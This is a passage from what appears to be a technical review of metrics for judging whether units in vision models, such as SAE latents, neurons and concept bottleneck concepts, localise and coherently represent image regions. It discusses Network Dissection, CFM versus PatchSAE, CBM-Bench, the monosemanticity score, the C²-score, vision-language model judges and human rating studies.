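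Network Dissection can also pick a related concept instead of the one people name. People described one AlexNet unit as responding to windows, but its best match in Broden was the texture "chequered". For another unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection returned "crosswalk". It is hard to tell which label is right in such cases, because the highlighted images can fit both. A few photographs of windows, for example, fit both "windows" and "chequered".

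A match does not always show that a unit localises something. Broden has pixel-level masks for objects, parts and materials, but its scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A match with "chequered" therefore shows only that the unit is active in the right images, not where in them it should be active. The networks above that learned without human labels had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors, so their total detector counts overstate the evidence that their units mark regions.

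Purity scores also depend on how finely the annotators divided objects into parts. Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping Plato's Cave* that a unit for wheels gets a worse score if the annotators labelled the rim and the tyre separately, even though nothing is wrong with the unit.

### From Pham and colleagues to scores for latents

Pham and colleagues compared ten methods that explain a classifier's decisions through visual concepts. One was their own, CAVE, which matches parts of an image to a simple three-dimensional model of each class. They tested the methods on Pascal-Part, a dataset of common objects with masks for their parts, and measured IoU with the parts, coverage of the whole object, and the concentration of each concept within a single part.

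The IoU scores were low for every method, from 0.062 to 0.152, with CAVE the highest. A version of PIP-Net had the best concentration score but the worst IoU. This can happen because a concept that marks only a small piece of a dog's head is very concentrated within the head but covers little of it.

They also tested whether a concept marks the same place on an object seen from different angles, by projecting each concept's regions onto a three-dimensional model of the object and comparing the results across images. This test can distinguish the front wheel of a bicycle from the back one, whereas Broden would label both "wheel". CAVE again did best, scoring 1.053 against 1.253 for the next method (lower is better). But it is the only one of the ten built around three-dimensional models, and it needs annotated poses for training.

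Wittenmayer and colleagues adapted these measures to compare CFM with other methods on two datasets. PartImageNet has masks for the parts of objects in ImageNet photographs. COCO-Stuff has masks for everyday scenes, covering both countable things, such as cars, and "stuff" without a definite shape, such as grass and sky.

Their first two scores use the same ingredients in a different order. For latent c, label l and image x, write IoU(c, l, x) for the overlap in that image. Then

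$$\text{Locality} = \operatorname*{mean}_{l}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\max_{c}\;\text{IoU}(c,l,x)$$

$$\text{Consistency} = \operatorname*{mean}_{l}\;\max_{c}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\text{IoU}(c,l,x)$$

Locality picks the best latent for each label in each image, then averages the scores. It measures whether some latent fits the labelled region, even if that latent differs between images. Consistency uses the same latent for a label in all images, choosing the one with the highest average score.

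Locality can be much higher than consistency. Suppose 40 images each show an animal's head, and each of four latents covers the head with an IoU of 0.6 in a different ten images and is inactive in the other 30. Some latent scores 0.6 in every image, so locality is 0.6. But each latent's average over the 40 images is 0.6 × 10/40 = 0.15, so consistency is 0.15.

This calculation counts the 30 images where the latent is inactive as zeros, as the current version of the paper does. The formula in an earlier version averages only over images where the latent is active and the label is present, which would give a consistency of 0.6 here. Both versions report the same results for CFM, so the change may just correct the description.

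A consistency of 0.15 could mean two things. If the choice among the four latents seems arbitrary, none of them represents heads in any useful sense. But if one is active on dogs' heads, one on cats', one on bears' and one on goats', all four may be excellent units, and the label "head" is just broader than any of them. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the images or using finer labels.

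This problem affects PartImageNet, which has only 40 part labels for 158 object classes. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) reports that a classifier given only the correct part labels for each image identified the class just 12% of the time, approximately. Any backbone that does much better must represent many things that PartImageNet doesn't label. Neither score credits a latent for marking one of those things, however well it does so.

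The third score, impurity, measures how a latent's activation is divided among the labelled regions of an image, counting the unlabelled background as a region. It is the entropy of those shares, using the same formula as PatchSAE's label entropy, averaged over the images where the latent is active and over latents. If all of a latent's activation falls within one region, its impurity is 0. With natural logarithms, a 90% to 10% split between two regions gives 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69.

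A latent can get a perfect impurity score of 0 without marking any annotated part. On PartImageNet, a latent that is active only on grass scores 0 because grass is background, and so does one that is active on a single patch well inside a dog's body. A low impurity is therefore useful only together with high locality or consistency.

### How CFM compares

Wittenmayer and colleagues compared CFM with PatchSAE and SALF-CBM. SALF-CBM is a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores an image for a list of named concepts and then chooses a class from those scores alone. Its list of concepts is fixed in advance, and it produces a map for each one.

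They also included two SAEs, DN-CBM and MSAE, that take one vector for the whole image and so have no activation maps. For these, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network to estimate how much each pixel contributed to a latent. In the table below, locality and consistency are percentages, and lower impurity is better. "Parts" means PartImageNet and "stuff" means COCO-Stuff.

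| Score | SALF-CBM | DN-CBM with LRP | MSAE with LRP | PatchSAE | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locality, parts | 16.4 | 18.7 | 20.9 | 32.2 | 44.3 |
| Locality, stuff | 19.5 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
| Consistency, parts | 9.9 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| Consistency, stuff | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| Impurity, parts | 0.841 | 0.761 | 0.833 | 0.353 | 0.333 |
| Impurity, stuff | 1.143 | 1.235 | 1.198 | 0.663 | 0.539 |

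The two SAEs trained on patch tokens have much higher locality than the other three methods, and less than half their impurity on PartImageNet. This is the largest gap between the methods, so training on patches seems to matter more than any other factor in this comparison.

CFM's lead over PatchSAE is mainly in locality. On COCO-Stuff, its consistency is only 0.4 points higher. So CFM is clearly more likely to have some latent that fits a given region, but only slightly better at using the same latent for regions of the same kind.

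A locality of 44% should be judged against a maximum below 100%, because a map made of 16-pixel patches can't follow an outline exactly. For a square object 80 pixels on a side that sits half a patch off the grid in both directions, the best possible choice of whole patches gives an IoU of 0.73. For a 10-by-10-pixel bird's eye inside one patch, the best is 100/256, or 0.39. Interpolation changes these figures somewhat, but the maximum for small parts remains low.

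The minimum isn't zero either. A latent active on every patch has an IoU equal to the label's share of the image, so it would score 0.4 for a sky that fills 40% of a photograph. The position latents described earlier could score even higher for sky or grass. Locality also takes the best of many latents, and the more candidates there are, the better the best one will fit by chance. Alshami and colleagues counted about 85 active CFM latents per image on PartImageNet. A fair baseline would shuffle the maps between images and recompute locality. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the 44% reflects a real match.

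Luck is unlikely to explain why CFM beats PatchSAE, though, because PatchSAE has many more chances of a lucky fit. It has far more latents, and far more of them are active at each patch.

### Fitting a region without representing it

Wittenmayer and colleagues also trained several variants of CFM on ImageNet, changing one choice at a time. The table gives their scores on PartImageNet.

| Variant | Locality | Consistency | Impurity |
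|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CFM, 12 latents active per patch | 43.4 | 15.4 | 0.338 |
| Without smoothing the tokens | 43.2 | 11.8 | 0.219 |
| 6 latents active per patch | 39.9 | 16.0 | 0.355 |
| 128 latents active per patch | 50.2 | 13.1 | 0.332 |
| BatchTopK without the Matryoshka loss | 44.2 | 14.6 | 0.324 |
| L1 penalty instead | 48.0 | 2.8 | 0.688 |

The SAE with an L1 penalty has higher locality than standard CFM, but its consistency is only 2.8%. For almost any part in almost any image, some latent fits fairly well, but hardly any latent fits the same part across images. If we looked only at locality, or at well-chosen examples from single images, we would think this SAE was better than standard CFM.

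Allowing more active latents per patch has a milder effect in the same direction. Going from 6 to 128 raises locality by about ten points and lowers consistency by about three. More active latents give each region more candidates, which raises locality even if no individual latent improves, so locality is a poor guide for choosing how many to allow.

More surprisingly, smoothing made almost no difference to locality, even though giving all the patches of an object similar vectors would be expected to improve the fit to masks. It did raise consistency, from 11.8% to 15.4% on PartImageNet and from 8.1% to 13.2% on COCO-Stuff. Smoothing therefore seems to help mainly by making the same latent respond to the same kind of thing in different images. This fits with its large effect on segmentation, described earlier, because segmentation has to label each region correctly, and a latent that matches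 a region doesn't help unless we know what it represents.

Impurity was lower without smoothing, possibly because unsmoothed latents are active on smaller areas, which are less likely to cross a boundary. If so, the lower impurity is weak evidence about what the latents represent.

The same experiment also raises the question of why CFM scores higher than PatchSAE. Wittenmayer and colleagues describe CFM without smoothing as essentially PatchSAE with some modifications for other tasks. But its locality is 43.2%, compared with 32.2% for PatchSAE, even though both were trained on ImageNet. Smoothing can't explain this gap. The L1 penalty can't explain it by itself either, since CFM with an L1 penalty reaches 48.0%. One possible explanation is the choice of vectors. CFM builds on a way of reading CLIP's last attention layer that keeps more local detail, while PatchSAE uses ordinary layer-11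 tokens. Training the same SAE on both kinds of vector would show whether this causes the gap.

A better classifier doesn't necessarily have better maps. When Wittenmayer and colleagues applied CFM to SigLIP-2, a much larger model, ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.8% to 86.2%, but locality on PartImageNet fell from 43.4% to 39.4% and consistency from 15.4% to 14.9%.

Consistency has its own bias, which these comparisons share. It favours SAEs with more latents because it selects and scores the best latent for each label on the same images. Selecting the latent on half of the images and scoring it on the other half would remove this advantage. The score would also be more useful, because it would measure how well a name such as "wheel" holds for new images.

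### Pointing games

IoU requires a threshold to turn the map into a region. The pointing game avoids this by using only the map's highest point. If that point falls inside the mask, it counts as a hit, and the score is the share of images with a hit. The test is easy to understand, but a map that is almost equally bright everywhere can score as well as one that marks only the object.

The energy pointing game uses the whole map. With $A^+(p)$ for the map's value at pixel p, after setting negative values to zero, and M for the mask, the score is

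$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

or the share of the map's total brightness that lies inside the mask. In the example with 20 active patches, 15 of them on the object, the score would be 0.75 if all 20 were equally bright. For a map with only two levels, on and off, it is the same as precision.

Like precision, it also doesn't reward coverage. A latent active on one patch in the middle of a bus gets a perfect score. This is suitable for testing whether a model responds to the bus at all, but not whether a unit marks the whole bus.

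The score for an uninformative map depends on the size of the mask. A map spread evenly over the image scores 0.05 for a part that covers 5% of the image and 0.5 for an object that covers half. Dividing the score by the mask's share of the image would make results for large and small regions easier to compare.

### CBM-Bench

Alshami and colleagues used the energy pointing game to test whether a model that correctly predicts "this bird has a red crown" bases that prediction on the crown. They tested six concept bottleneck models, all with a ResNet-50 backbone, that had learned their concepts from human labels. Unlike an SAE latent, each concept has a fixed name, so there is no need to search for the best match.

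Alshami and colleagues used three datasets, which were PartImageNet, a version of Pascal-Part with one object per image, and CUB, which contains bird photographs labelled with attributes such as beak colour. They made a map for each concept with Grad-CAM, which adds up the maps of a convolutional layer, giving more weight to those with a stronger effect on the chosen output.

Most of the models predicted concepts accurately but localised them poorly. On PartImageNet, all six had a concept accuracy of 98% or 99%, yet only 11% to 17% of the map fell inside the right part. On Pascal-Part, five of the six had an accuracy of 96% or 97%, but localisation scores of 6% to 7%. Localisation scores on CUB were higher, from 26% to 40%.

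Some of this gap comes from how the two measures are calculated. Most of the 40 parts in PartImageNet are absent from any one image. If an animal has four labelled parts, a model that predicts "absent" for everything is right 90% of the time, so 98% is less impressive than it sounds. Small parts also lower the localisation scores. A score of 6% could be close to chance for one part and several times better than chance for another. Alshami and colleagues note that small parts make Pascal-Part harder to score well on, but their scores don't correct for size.

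Even so, separate evidence suggests that the CUB models don't rely on the right regions. Alshami and colleagues tested them on synthetic images in which one of a bird's attributes had been replaced. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have learned which attributes go with each species, and to predict the usual set when they recognise the bird. CUB may encourage this because it assigns attributes to whole species, even when an attribute is hidden in a particular photograph.

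A concept can also consistently mark the wrong region. Alshami and colleagues used DINOv2 features to compare the regions that each concept marks in different images. They found moderate similarity even where the regions overlapped poorly with the masks. They suggest that the maps often cover the whole object or a large area around the part. For example, a "beak" map that always covers the entire bird would mark similar regions across images without localising the beak.

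The results depended heavily on the attribution method. Alshami and colleagues repeated the test with Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens the Grad-CAM map with pixel-level detail, and Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by the output's sensitivity to it. On CUB, scores for the same six models ranged from 26% to 40% with Grad-CAM, from 53% to 68% with Guided Grad-CAM, and from 22% to 29% with Input×Gradient.

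If the methods at least ranked the models in the same order, they would still be useful for comparisons. The Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient | Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
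| PartImageNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.26 |

With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only one of the nine correlations does, and it is between two closely related methods. MCBM ranked last on Pascal-Part under both Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, but first under Input×Gradient. Many of the differences between models were also very small, so small changes in score could reorder them.

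The finding that localisation is poor is more reliable than the rankings. No method scored above 23% on PartImageNet, and all scored below 10% on Pascal-Part.

These results are for supervised concepts in a convolutional network and don't transfer directly to SAE latents. Alshami and colleagues included CFM, MSAE and DN-CBM in their benchmark but didn't give these methods localisation scores, because latents have no predefined concept to compare with a mask. A latent trained on patch tokens also has its own activation map, so one can measure the map's overlap with a mask without choosing an attribution method.

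The choice of attribution method also matters when a comparison includes units without maps of their own. In the comparison with CFM, the scores for DN-CBM and MSAE depend on LRP as well as on their latents, and another attribution method might have given different scores. PatchSAE and CFM have their own maps, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

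## Can coherence be scored without annotated masks?

Mask-based scores miss whatever the annotators left out. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) shows SAE latents that respond to ships' masts, the white blaze on a dog's face and the windows of a minivan. PartImageNet has no label for masts, and its part labels are too coarse to isolate the blaze or the windows. Other latents respond to grass, helmets and floral dresses, which lie outside the annotated objects.

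One alternative is to check whether the regions that a unit marks in different images resemble each other, without labelling them. Researchers usually measure this resemblance with a second trained network. Some scores give that network only the whole images, while others also use the unit's map, and this choice largely determines what a high score means.

### Comparing whole images

Label entropy, described earlier, needs class labels but no masks. The Machine Interpretability Score, from 2024, needs neither. It automates a psychophysics task by using a model of perceptual similarity to predict which new images will activate a unit, given examples that activate it strongly and weakly. The model compares whole images, so the score doesn't measure where in an image the unit is active.

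Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a more direct measure, the monosemanticity score. It takes a large set of images, the unit's activation on each, and an embedding of each image, meaning a single vector that a separate network computes for it. That network is usually DINOv2. With $a_n$ for the unit's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\mathbf{e}_n$ for the embedding, the score is

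$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m \cos(\mathbf{e}_n, \mathbf{e}_m)}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, giving the most weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. Suppose a unit has activations of 1, 1 and 0.5 on three images and zero on all others. The first two images have a similarity of 0.8, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The three pairs have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.45.

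The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a latent active on 50 of 50,000 images could score at most about one millionth. The best latents score close to 1, so the reported values must be weighted averages like the one above.

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the class token of a large CLIP model. The best latent in each SAE scored between 0.57 and 1.00, compared with 0.01 for the best of CLIP's own neurons. Averages were much lower. In the last layer, a Matryoshka SAE with four latents per dimension averaged 0.23, and one with 64 per dimension averaged 0.13, even though the second had the higher maximum. A score of 1.00 requires nearly identical embeddings, so it may come from a latent that is active on only a few near-duplicate images.

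The comparison with neurons is not entirely fair, because a neuron has some activation on almost every image. After rescaling, nearly every pair of images gets a substantial weight, so the neuron's score is close to the average similarity of two random images, whatever its top-activating images show. This would explain why the neurons' scores hardly vary, with a mean of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. Scoring both kinds of unit on the same number of top-activating images would separate the effect of coherence from that of sparsity.

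Sparsity also affects comparisons between SAEs. When Pach and colleagues lowered the number of active latents from 50 to one, the mean score rose from 0.07 to 0.37, but the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed fell from 75% to 31%. Ranking SAEs by this score alone would favour one that misses most of what the network represents.

### How often the monosemanticity score agrees with people

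To test the score, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 top-activating images for each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". In total, 71 raters judged 1,000 pairs, with three answers per pair and a majority vote. The units included CLIP's own neurons and latents from three SAEs.

The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 79.0% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement rose with the difference between the two scores, from 56% when they differed by less than 0.1 to 66% when they differed by 0.1 to 0.2 and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. For the largest differences, the main text reports 93.5% and the appendix 100%.

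The score is therefore good at separating clearly coherent units from clearly incoherent ones, but close to guessing for units with similar scores. Most latents score low, with an average around 0.2, so many pairs will differ by less than 0.2. Averages over thousands of latents can still be informative, since errors on individual units partly cancel.

The score cannot detect a badly placed map. The study's class-token SAEs have no maps, and its raters saw only whole images. To score a patch-level latent this way, one has to reduce its map to a single number per image, such as the mean over patches.

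A latent could be active in every photograph of a hen, but on the fence in one, the ground in another and the sky in a third. Its score would still be high because the photographs are alike. Moving the active patches within each photograph would not change the score.

Conversely, a latent for stripes might mark the stripes on zebras, shirts and awnings with perfect accuracy and still get a low score, because the photographs have little else in common. This may partly explain why latents in CLIP's middle layers score only 0.03 to 0.06 on average, compared with about 0.2 near the end of the network.

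### The C²-score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed the C²-score to compare marked regions instead. They introduced it with FaCT, an image classifier that contains an SAE. FaCT's other layers use a design called B-cos, in which any activation equals a sum of contributions from individual pixels, so each concept has an attribution map at full image resolution. For an SAE without such a map, one can use the activation map.

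Parchami-Araghi and colleagues first compute DINOv2 features for each image and enlarge the feature grid to the size of the image with LoftUp, a trained upsampler. They then subtract the average feature vector over the dataset. Without this subtraction, the enlarged features of a broom were noticeably similar to those of unrelated objects in other images.

Next, they scale the concept's map A so that it adds up to one, and use it to take a weighted average of the features h over all pixels p. This gives one vector for each image I:

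$$\mathbf{e}_I = \sum_p A_I(p)\,\mathbf{h}_I(p)$$

If the map marks only a helmet, the vector describes the helmet and the rest of the picture drops out. The final step compares these vectors between images, where $s_I$ is the concept's activation on image I, scaled to add up to one over the dataset:

$$\text{Consistency} = \sum_{I \neq J} s_I s_J \cos(\mathbf{e}_I, \mathbf{e}_J)$$

A model's C²-score is the average consistency of its concepts minus the consistency of a random concept, whose map is random on every image.

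Because the sum leaves out each image's comparison with itself, the weights add up to less than one. A perfectly coherent concept can score only 0.9 if it is equally active on ten images, and only 0.8 if it is equally active on five. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use the top 5% of the images that activate a concept, with a minimum of ten where available, and discard concepts active on fewer than five. Rare concepts are therefore scored on fewer images, which puts them at a small disadvantage.

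### What the random concept corrects for

The subtraction matters for methods that extract separate concepts for each class. Pictures of hens are fairly similar, so even a random map has high consistency when all the images show hens. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured a random consistency of 0.0005 over all of ImageNet and an average of 0.40 within single classes. Subtracting it therefore lowers a class-specific method's score by 0.40 on average, but barely changes the score of a method with shared concepts.

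The correction creates two problems. A class-specific method can't score above about 0.6, even if its concepts are perfect. And because the correction subtracts the value for the whole dataset, a latent in a shared dictionary that happens to be active on only one class would score about 0.40 with a completely random map.

A C² of around 0.4 is therefore not evidence by itself that maps mark the right regions. A simple control would be to keep each latent's images and activation strengths, replace every map with a uniform one, and report how far the score falls, since only that drop would be due to the maps.

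### Results for FaCT

In the last block of a ResNet-50 built from B-cos layers, the network's own channels had a C² of 0.09 and FaCT's latents had 0.37. In the third of four blocks of a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, the scores were 0.11 and 0.39. Sparsity may again explain some of this difference. A channel active on every image is scored on 5% of the dataset, while a latent active on 1% of images is scored on only 0.05% of the dataset, and those few images are probably more alike.

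Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also compared C² with 38 people's ratings of how interpretable a sample of late-layer concepts was. For every participant, concepts with a higher C² tended to get better ratings. The Spearman correlation was above 0.4 for 33 participants and above 0.7 for 20. This is encouraging, but as the researchers acknowledge, the study was designed to compare FaCT with ordinary channels, not to test the score. Participants also saw some concepts without their maps, so part of the agreement is about which images belong together.

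### Results for CFM

Wittenmayer and colleagues measured C² on ImageNet for CFM and two other methods that produce their own maps. CFM scored 0.465, while SALF-CBM and PatchSAE both scored just under 0.30. PatchSAE had an advantage over the main version of CFM because it was trained on ImageNet, while CFM was trained on captioned web images. Training CFM on ImageNet as well raised its score to 0.561.

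That increase is a reason to be careful when comparing C² between papers. An SAE trained on web images has latents for things that rarely appear in ImageNet, and the ImageNet images that activate those latents most strongly may have little in common. The same latent could score much better on a dataset that contains what it responds to.

The table shows C² for the versions of CFM trained on ImageNet, next to their mask-based consistency on PartImageNet.

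| Variant | C² | Consistency, parts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 latents active per patch | 0.570 | 16.0 |
| BatchTopK without the Matryoshka loss | 0.567 | 14.6 |
| Standard CFM, 12 latents active per patch | 0.561 | 15.4 |
| 32 latents active per patch | 0.557 | 14.0 |
| 64 latents active per patch | 0.556 | 13.0 |
| 128 latents active per patch | 0.550 | 13.1 |
| TopK without the Matryoshka loss | 0.543 | 14.3 |
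| Without smoothing the tokens | 0.442 | 11.8 |
| L1 penalty instead | 0.315 | 2.8 |

The two scores rank the nine variants similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87, although only one uses human masks. Both put the L1 version last and the unsmoothed version second to last. The top seven differ by less than 0.03 in C², so their order may not mean much.

PatchSAE's L1 penalty may explain most of its disadvantage in coherence, since CFM scores almost as low when it uses an L1 penalty too. The penalty couldn't explain PatchSAE's disadvantage in locality.

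As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 8,000 and then 16,000, C² fell from 0.488 to 0.465 and then 0.418, while mask consistency stayed between 15.3% and 15.8%. This is probably because mask consistency uses only the best latent for each label, whereas C² averages over all latents. A larger dictionary can contain the same good latents plus many weaker ones, which lowers the average without affecting the best. A lower C² therefore doesn't show that the larger dictionary has fewer coherent latents in total.

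Another comparison shows that C² depends only loosely on the map. Wittenmayer and colleagues found that MSAE, the SAE trained on whole-image vectors, had about the same C² as CFM when its maps came from LRP. Yet on PartImageNet, those maps had less than half of CFM's locality and two and a half times its impurity. A map that covers much of a scene can still give similar vectors across images if the scenes are alike. DINOv2's patch tokens also carry information from outside their own patch, so a map that misses the object may still pick up features related to it.

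C² does use the marked region, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the region has sensible boundaries, and it doesn't identify what made the unit fire. A latent that responds to hens but always marks the straw beside them could score well, because patches of straw resemble each other.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can take images and maps together as input and answer a question about them in words. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 this way in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They studied neurons in vision transformers, not SAE latents, to find out whether neurons that recur in independently trained models respond to fewer kinds of things than other neurons do.

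For each neuron, they ranked 50,000 generated images by mean activation over patches and put the top 20 on one sheet. Each row shows an image, its activation map, and the two overlaid. They prompted the model to look at the highlighted areas and decide whether a single visual feature explains them all. The feature can be a texture or a shape, and it needn't have an obvious name. The model outputs yes or no, with a short description.

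In larger models, GPT-5.4 judged a larger share of recurring neurons monosemantic and a smaller share of other neurons. Both shares depend on the number of images on the sheet. When Dravid and colleagues raised that number from two to 50, GPT-5.4 judged fewer neurons monosemantic, since each extra image is another chance for a mismatch. The shares began to level off at about 20 images, and the gap between the two groups stayed stable throughout.

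Whether a unit counts as monosemantic also depends on how broad the categories are. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the category is mammals but polysemantic if the categories are species. They therefore use their results to compare groups of neurons, not to measure how many neurons are monosemantic.

A validation test checked whether the judge could predict a neuron's behaviour on new images. GPT-5.4 saw the usual sheet of 20 images with maps, followed by ten new images without maps, and had to pick out the new ones that activated the neuron strongly. Five of the ten were the next most activating images, and five came from the bottom half of the ranking. Over five runs with 100 neurons each, it classified 79.2% of the images correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Of the images it picked, 86.5% were strongly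 activating, but it missed about three in ten of the strongly activating images.

This shows that the model can often identify what a neuron responds to, at least well enough to separate strong examples from weak ones. A harder test would include images that resemble the top examples but leave the neuron inactive. The validation also doesn't compare the neurons judged monosemantic with the rest, so it doesn't directly test the yes-or-no verdict. Because the new images have no maps, the model could succeed by recognising the right kind of photograph without identifying where the neuron is active. Asking the model to choose between the neuron's real map on a new image and a map from another neuron would test location too.

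Wittenmayer and colleagues also showed a judge the marked regions when testing whether one latent represents a part or subtype of what another represents. For each latent, GPT-5.5 received five images and copies of them with the inactive areas faded to white. It judged both latents coherent in 727 of 1,000 pairs, so between 73% and 86% of its verdicts on individual latents must have been positive. Without control latents made from unrelated images, it is hard to know how many of these verdicts to trust.

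The test of the latents' names, by contrast, used no maps. GPT-5-mini received an image and a word and answered whether the image contained anything like what the word described. CFM's names did better than random names from its own vocabulary by 42.8 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for MSAE. This suggests that the names describe what is in the images, but a latent named "wheel" would pass whenever the image contained a wheel, even if the latent's map marked the road.

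A third test, Concept Polysemanticity Entropy, can be scored with or without maps. It uses a vision-language model to extract simple concepts from a unit's images, and is lower when the unit responds to fewer unrelated things. CFM's latents scored 0.869 on whole images and 0.814 when only the active regions were visible. CLIP's neurons scored 0.926 on whole images, so hiding the inactive regions improved the score about as much as replacing neurons with latents did. However, any mask would probably improve the score somewhat, because a smaller piece of a picture contains fewer things to describe. Testing randomly placed masks of the same size would show how much of the improvement depends on the mask's position.

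### Judging one vision model by the features of another

All of these scores depend on which things the judging network represents as similar. If DINOv2 gives yellow buses and yellow flowers very different features, a latent for yellow will get a low C² however reliably it marks the colour. A latent that mixes two things people can tell apart will get a high C² if DINOv2 gives both similar features. Networks trained on similar photographs may also share errors, in which case agreement between them would be weak evidence.

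Pach and colleagues tested how much their scores depend on the embedding model by replacing DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model. The average for CLIP's neurons rose from 0.0135 to 0.48, because CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly similar embeddings. The average for the Matryoshka SAE described above rose from 0.23 to 0.62. If the scores are rescaled so that the neurons' average is 0 and identical images score 1, the SAE scores 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP. Most of the increase therefore comes from the difference in scale, and raw scores from different embedding models aren't comparable. The two versions agreed with human raters about equally often.

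CFM's smoothing step relies on DINO, and C² then scores the result with DINO's successor, DINOv2. The smoothing could therefore raise the score simply by making the latents follow DINOv2's grouping of patches.

The mask scores suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Smoothing raised C² by 27%, from 0.442 to 0.561, but it also raised mask consistency on PartImageNet by 31%, and human annotators drew those masks without DINO. CFM scored well above PatchSAE even without smoothing. The size of its advantage in C² is still uncertain, and recomputing C² with features from a network unrelated to DINO would show how much of that advantage depends on the choice of network.

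## What do human raters find?

People can judge whether marked regions look alike without help from a second network. The two main methods are rating studies, in which people score a unit on a scale, and tasks with a right answer, such as choosing which of two new images activates the unit more. Ratings are quick but record only an opinion, while people can do well on the tasks only if they have learned something about the unit.

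### Rating marked regions

Wittenmayer and colleagues had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate CFM's latents. Each question showed a latent's five top-activating images and the regions where it was active, which the instructions call "focus regions". Five workers answered each question, rating the latent from 1 ("not consistent") to 5 ("completely consistent").

Of the 1,000 questions, 908 were about real latents, sampled equally from five groups that ranged from rarely to frequently active. The other 92 were controls, in which each image and its focus region came from a randomly chosen latent.

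All annotators were in the US, with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. They earned $2.00 for each set of 20 questions, which Wittenmayer and colleagues expected to take five minutes. The analysis excluded anyone who didn't answer the consent question or who rated a control above 3, which left 152 people.

The paper reports that users rated more than half of the latents "mostly" or "completely" consistent, and that more than 80% of annotators gave a score of at least 3 ("somewhat consistent"). The 80% presumably refers to ratings rather than annotators, since each annotator answered at least 20 questions.

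The first figure is more informative, because an annotator could give every random control set a 3 and still pass the screening rule. The rule also prevents the controls from serving as a baseline, because it excluded everyone who rated one highly. Some of those people may have been careful raters who noticed a real resemblance, since five random regions can all happen to show animals or fabric. The average control score before exclusions would show how much consistency people see in unrelated regions.

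The annotators rated only CFM, so the study can't show whether CFM's latents are more consistent than PatchSAE's or than CLIP's own neurons. Five images are also so few that a latent can look more consistent than it is. Among latents for which 80% of the most active regions show dogs' heads, about a third would show heads in all of their top five regions, but only about 1% would in all of their top 20.

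Rarer latents scored slightly higher, which Wittenmayer and colleagues expected because a general latent is active on more varied images. A latent for vehicles could be as reliable as one for yellow trams and still look less consistent.

Because raters saw the active regions, this study is more relevant to localisation than the one behind the monosemanticity score, which showed whole images. But the ratings measure coherence, not whether a map covers the whole object and only that object. Raters should call a latent completely consistent if it marks only the nose in five pictures of dogs, and also if it always marks the whole dog and the grass around it.

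It is also unclear how much the raters relied on the marked regions, since five photographs of dogs look consistent even without them. Showing another group of raters the same photographs, but with regions from other latents marked instead, would answer this.

In a second task, annotators saw the same kind of display and wrote a label of one or two words, or "NA" if they couldn't think of one. Their labels were closer in meaning to CFM's names for the latents than to names drawn at random from CFM's list, and the difference was highly significant. Comparing the annotators' labels with each other would also be a useful test of coherence. If five people independently write "mast", they have probably noticed the same thing, and the result doesn't depend on how generously each person gives scores.

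### Choosing the matching image

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison of neurons with learned units, in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments and analysed data from the 392 who passed their checks. To pass, participants had to get at least five of nine practice trials and four of five easy attention checks right, and finish in a normal amount of time. Participants earned $2.75 for 10 to 13 minutes.

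In each trial, nine images on the right of the screen strongly activated a unit and nine on the left didn't. Two new images appeared in the middle, and the participant had to choose the one that matched the images on the right. Each participant did 40 trials, all with neurons or all with dictionary units.

The dictionary units came from matrix factorisation, not SAEs. For each of 80 neurons in a network, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and split the layer's activations on those images into ten components. They kept the component that was most often the strongest. Each dictionary unit therefore has a matching neuron and should represent one of the things the neuron responds to.

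In the first experiment, participants could sometimes find the right answer without knowing what the unit responded to. If the images on the left all showed monkeys and one of the new images did too, they could simply choose the other one. In the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose images for the left side from the same categories as those on the right, or from the closest broader category. After reviewing the trials, they concluded that this had only partly solved the problem.

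| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary units | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, categories not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points | < 0.001 |
| ResNet50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points | < 0.001 |
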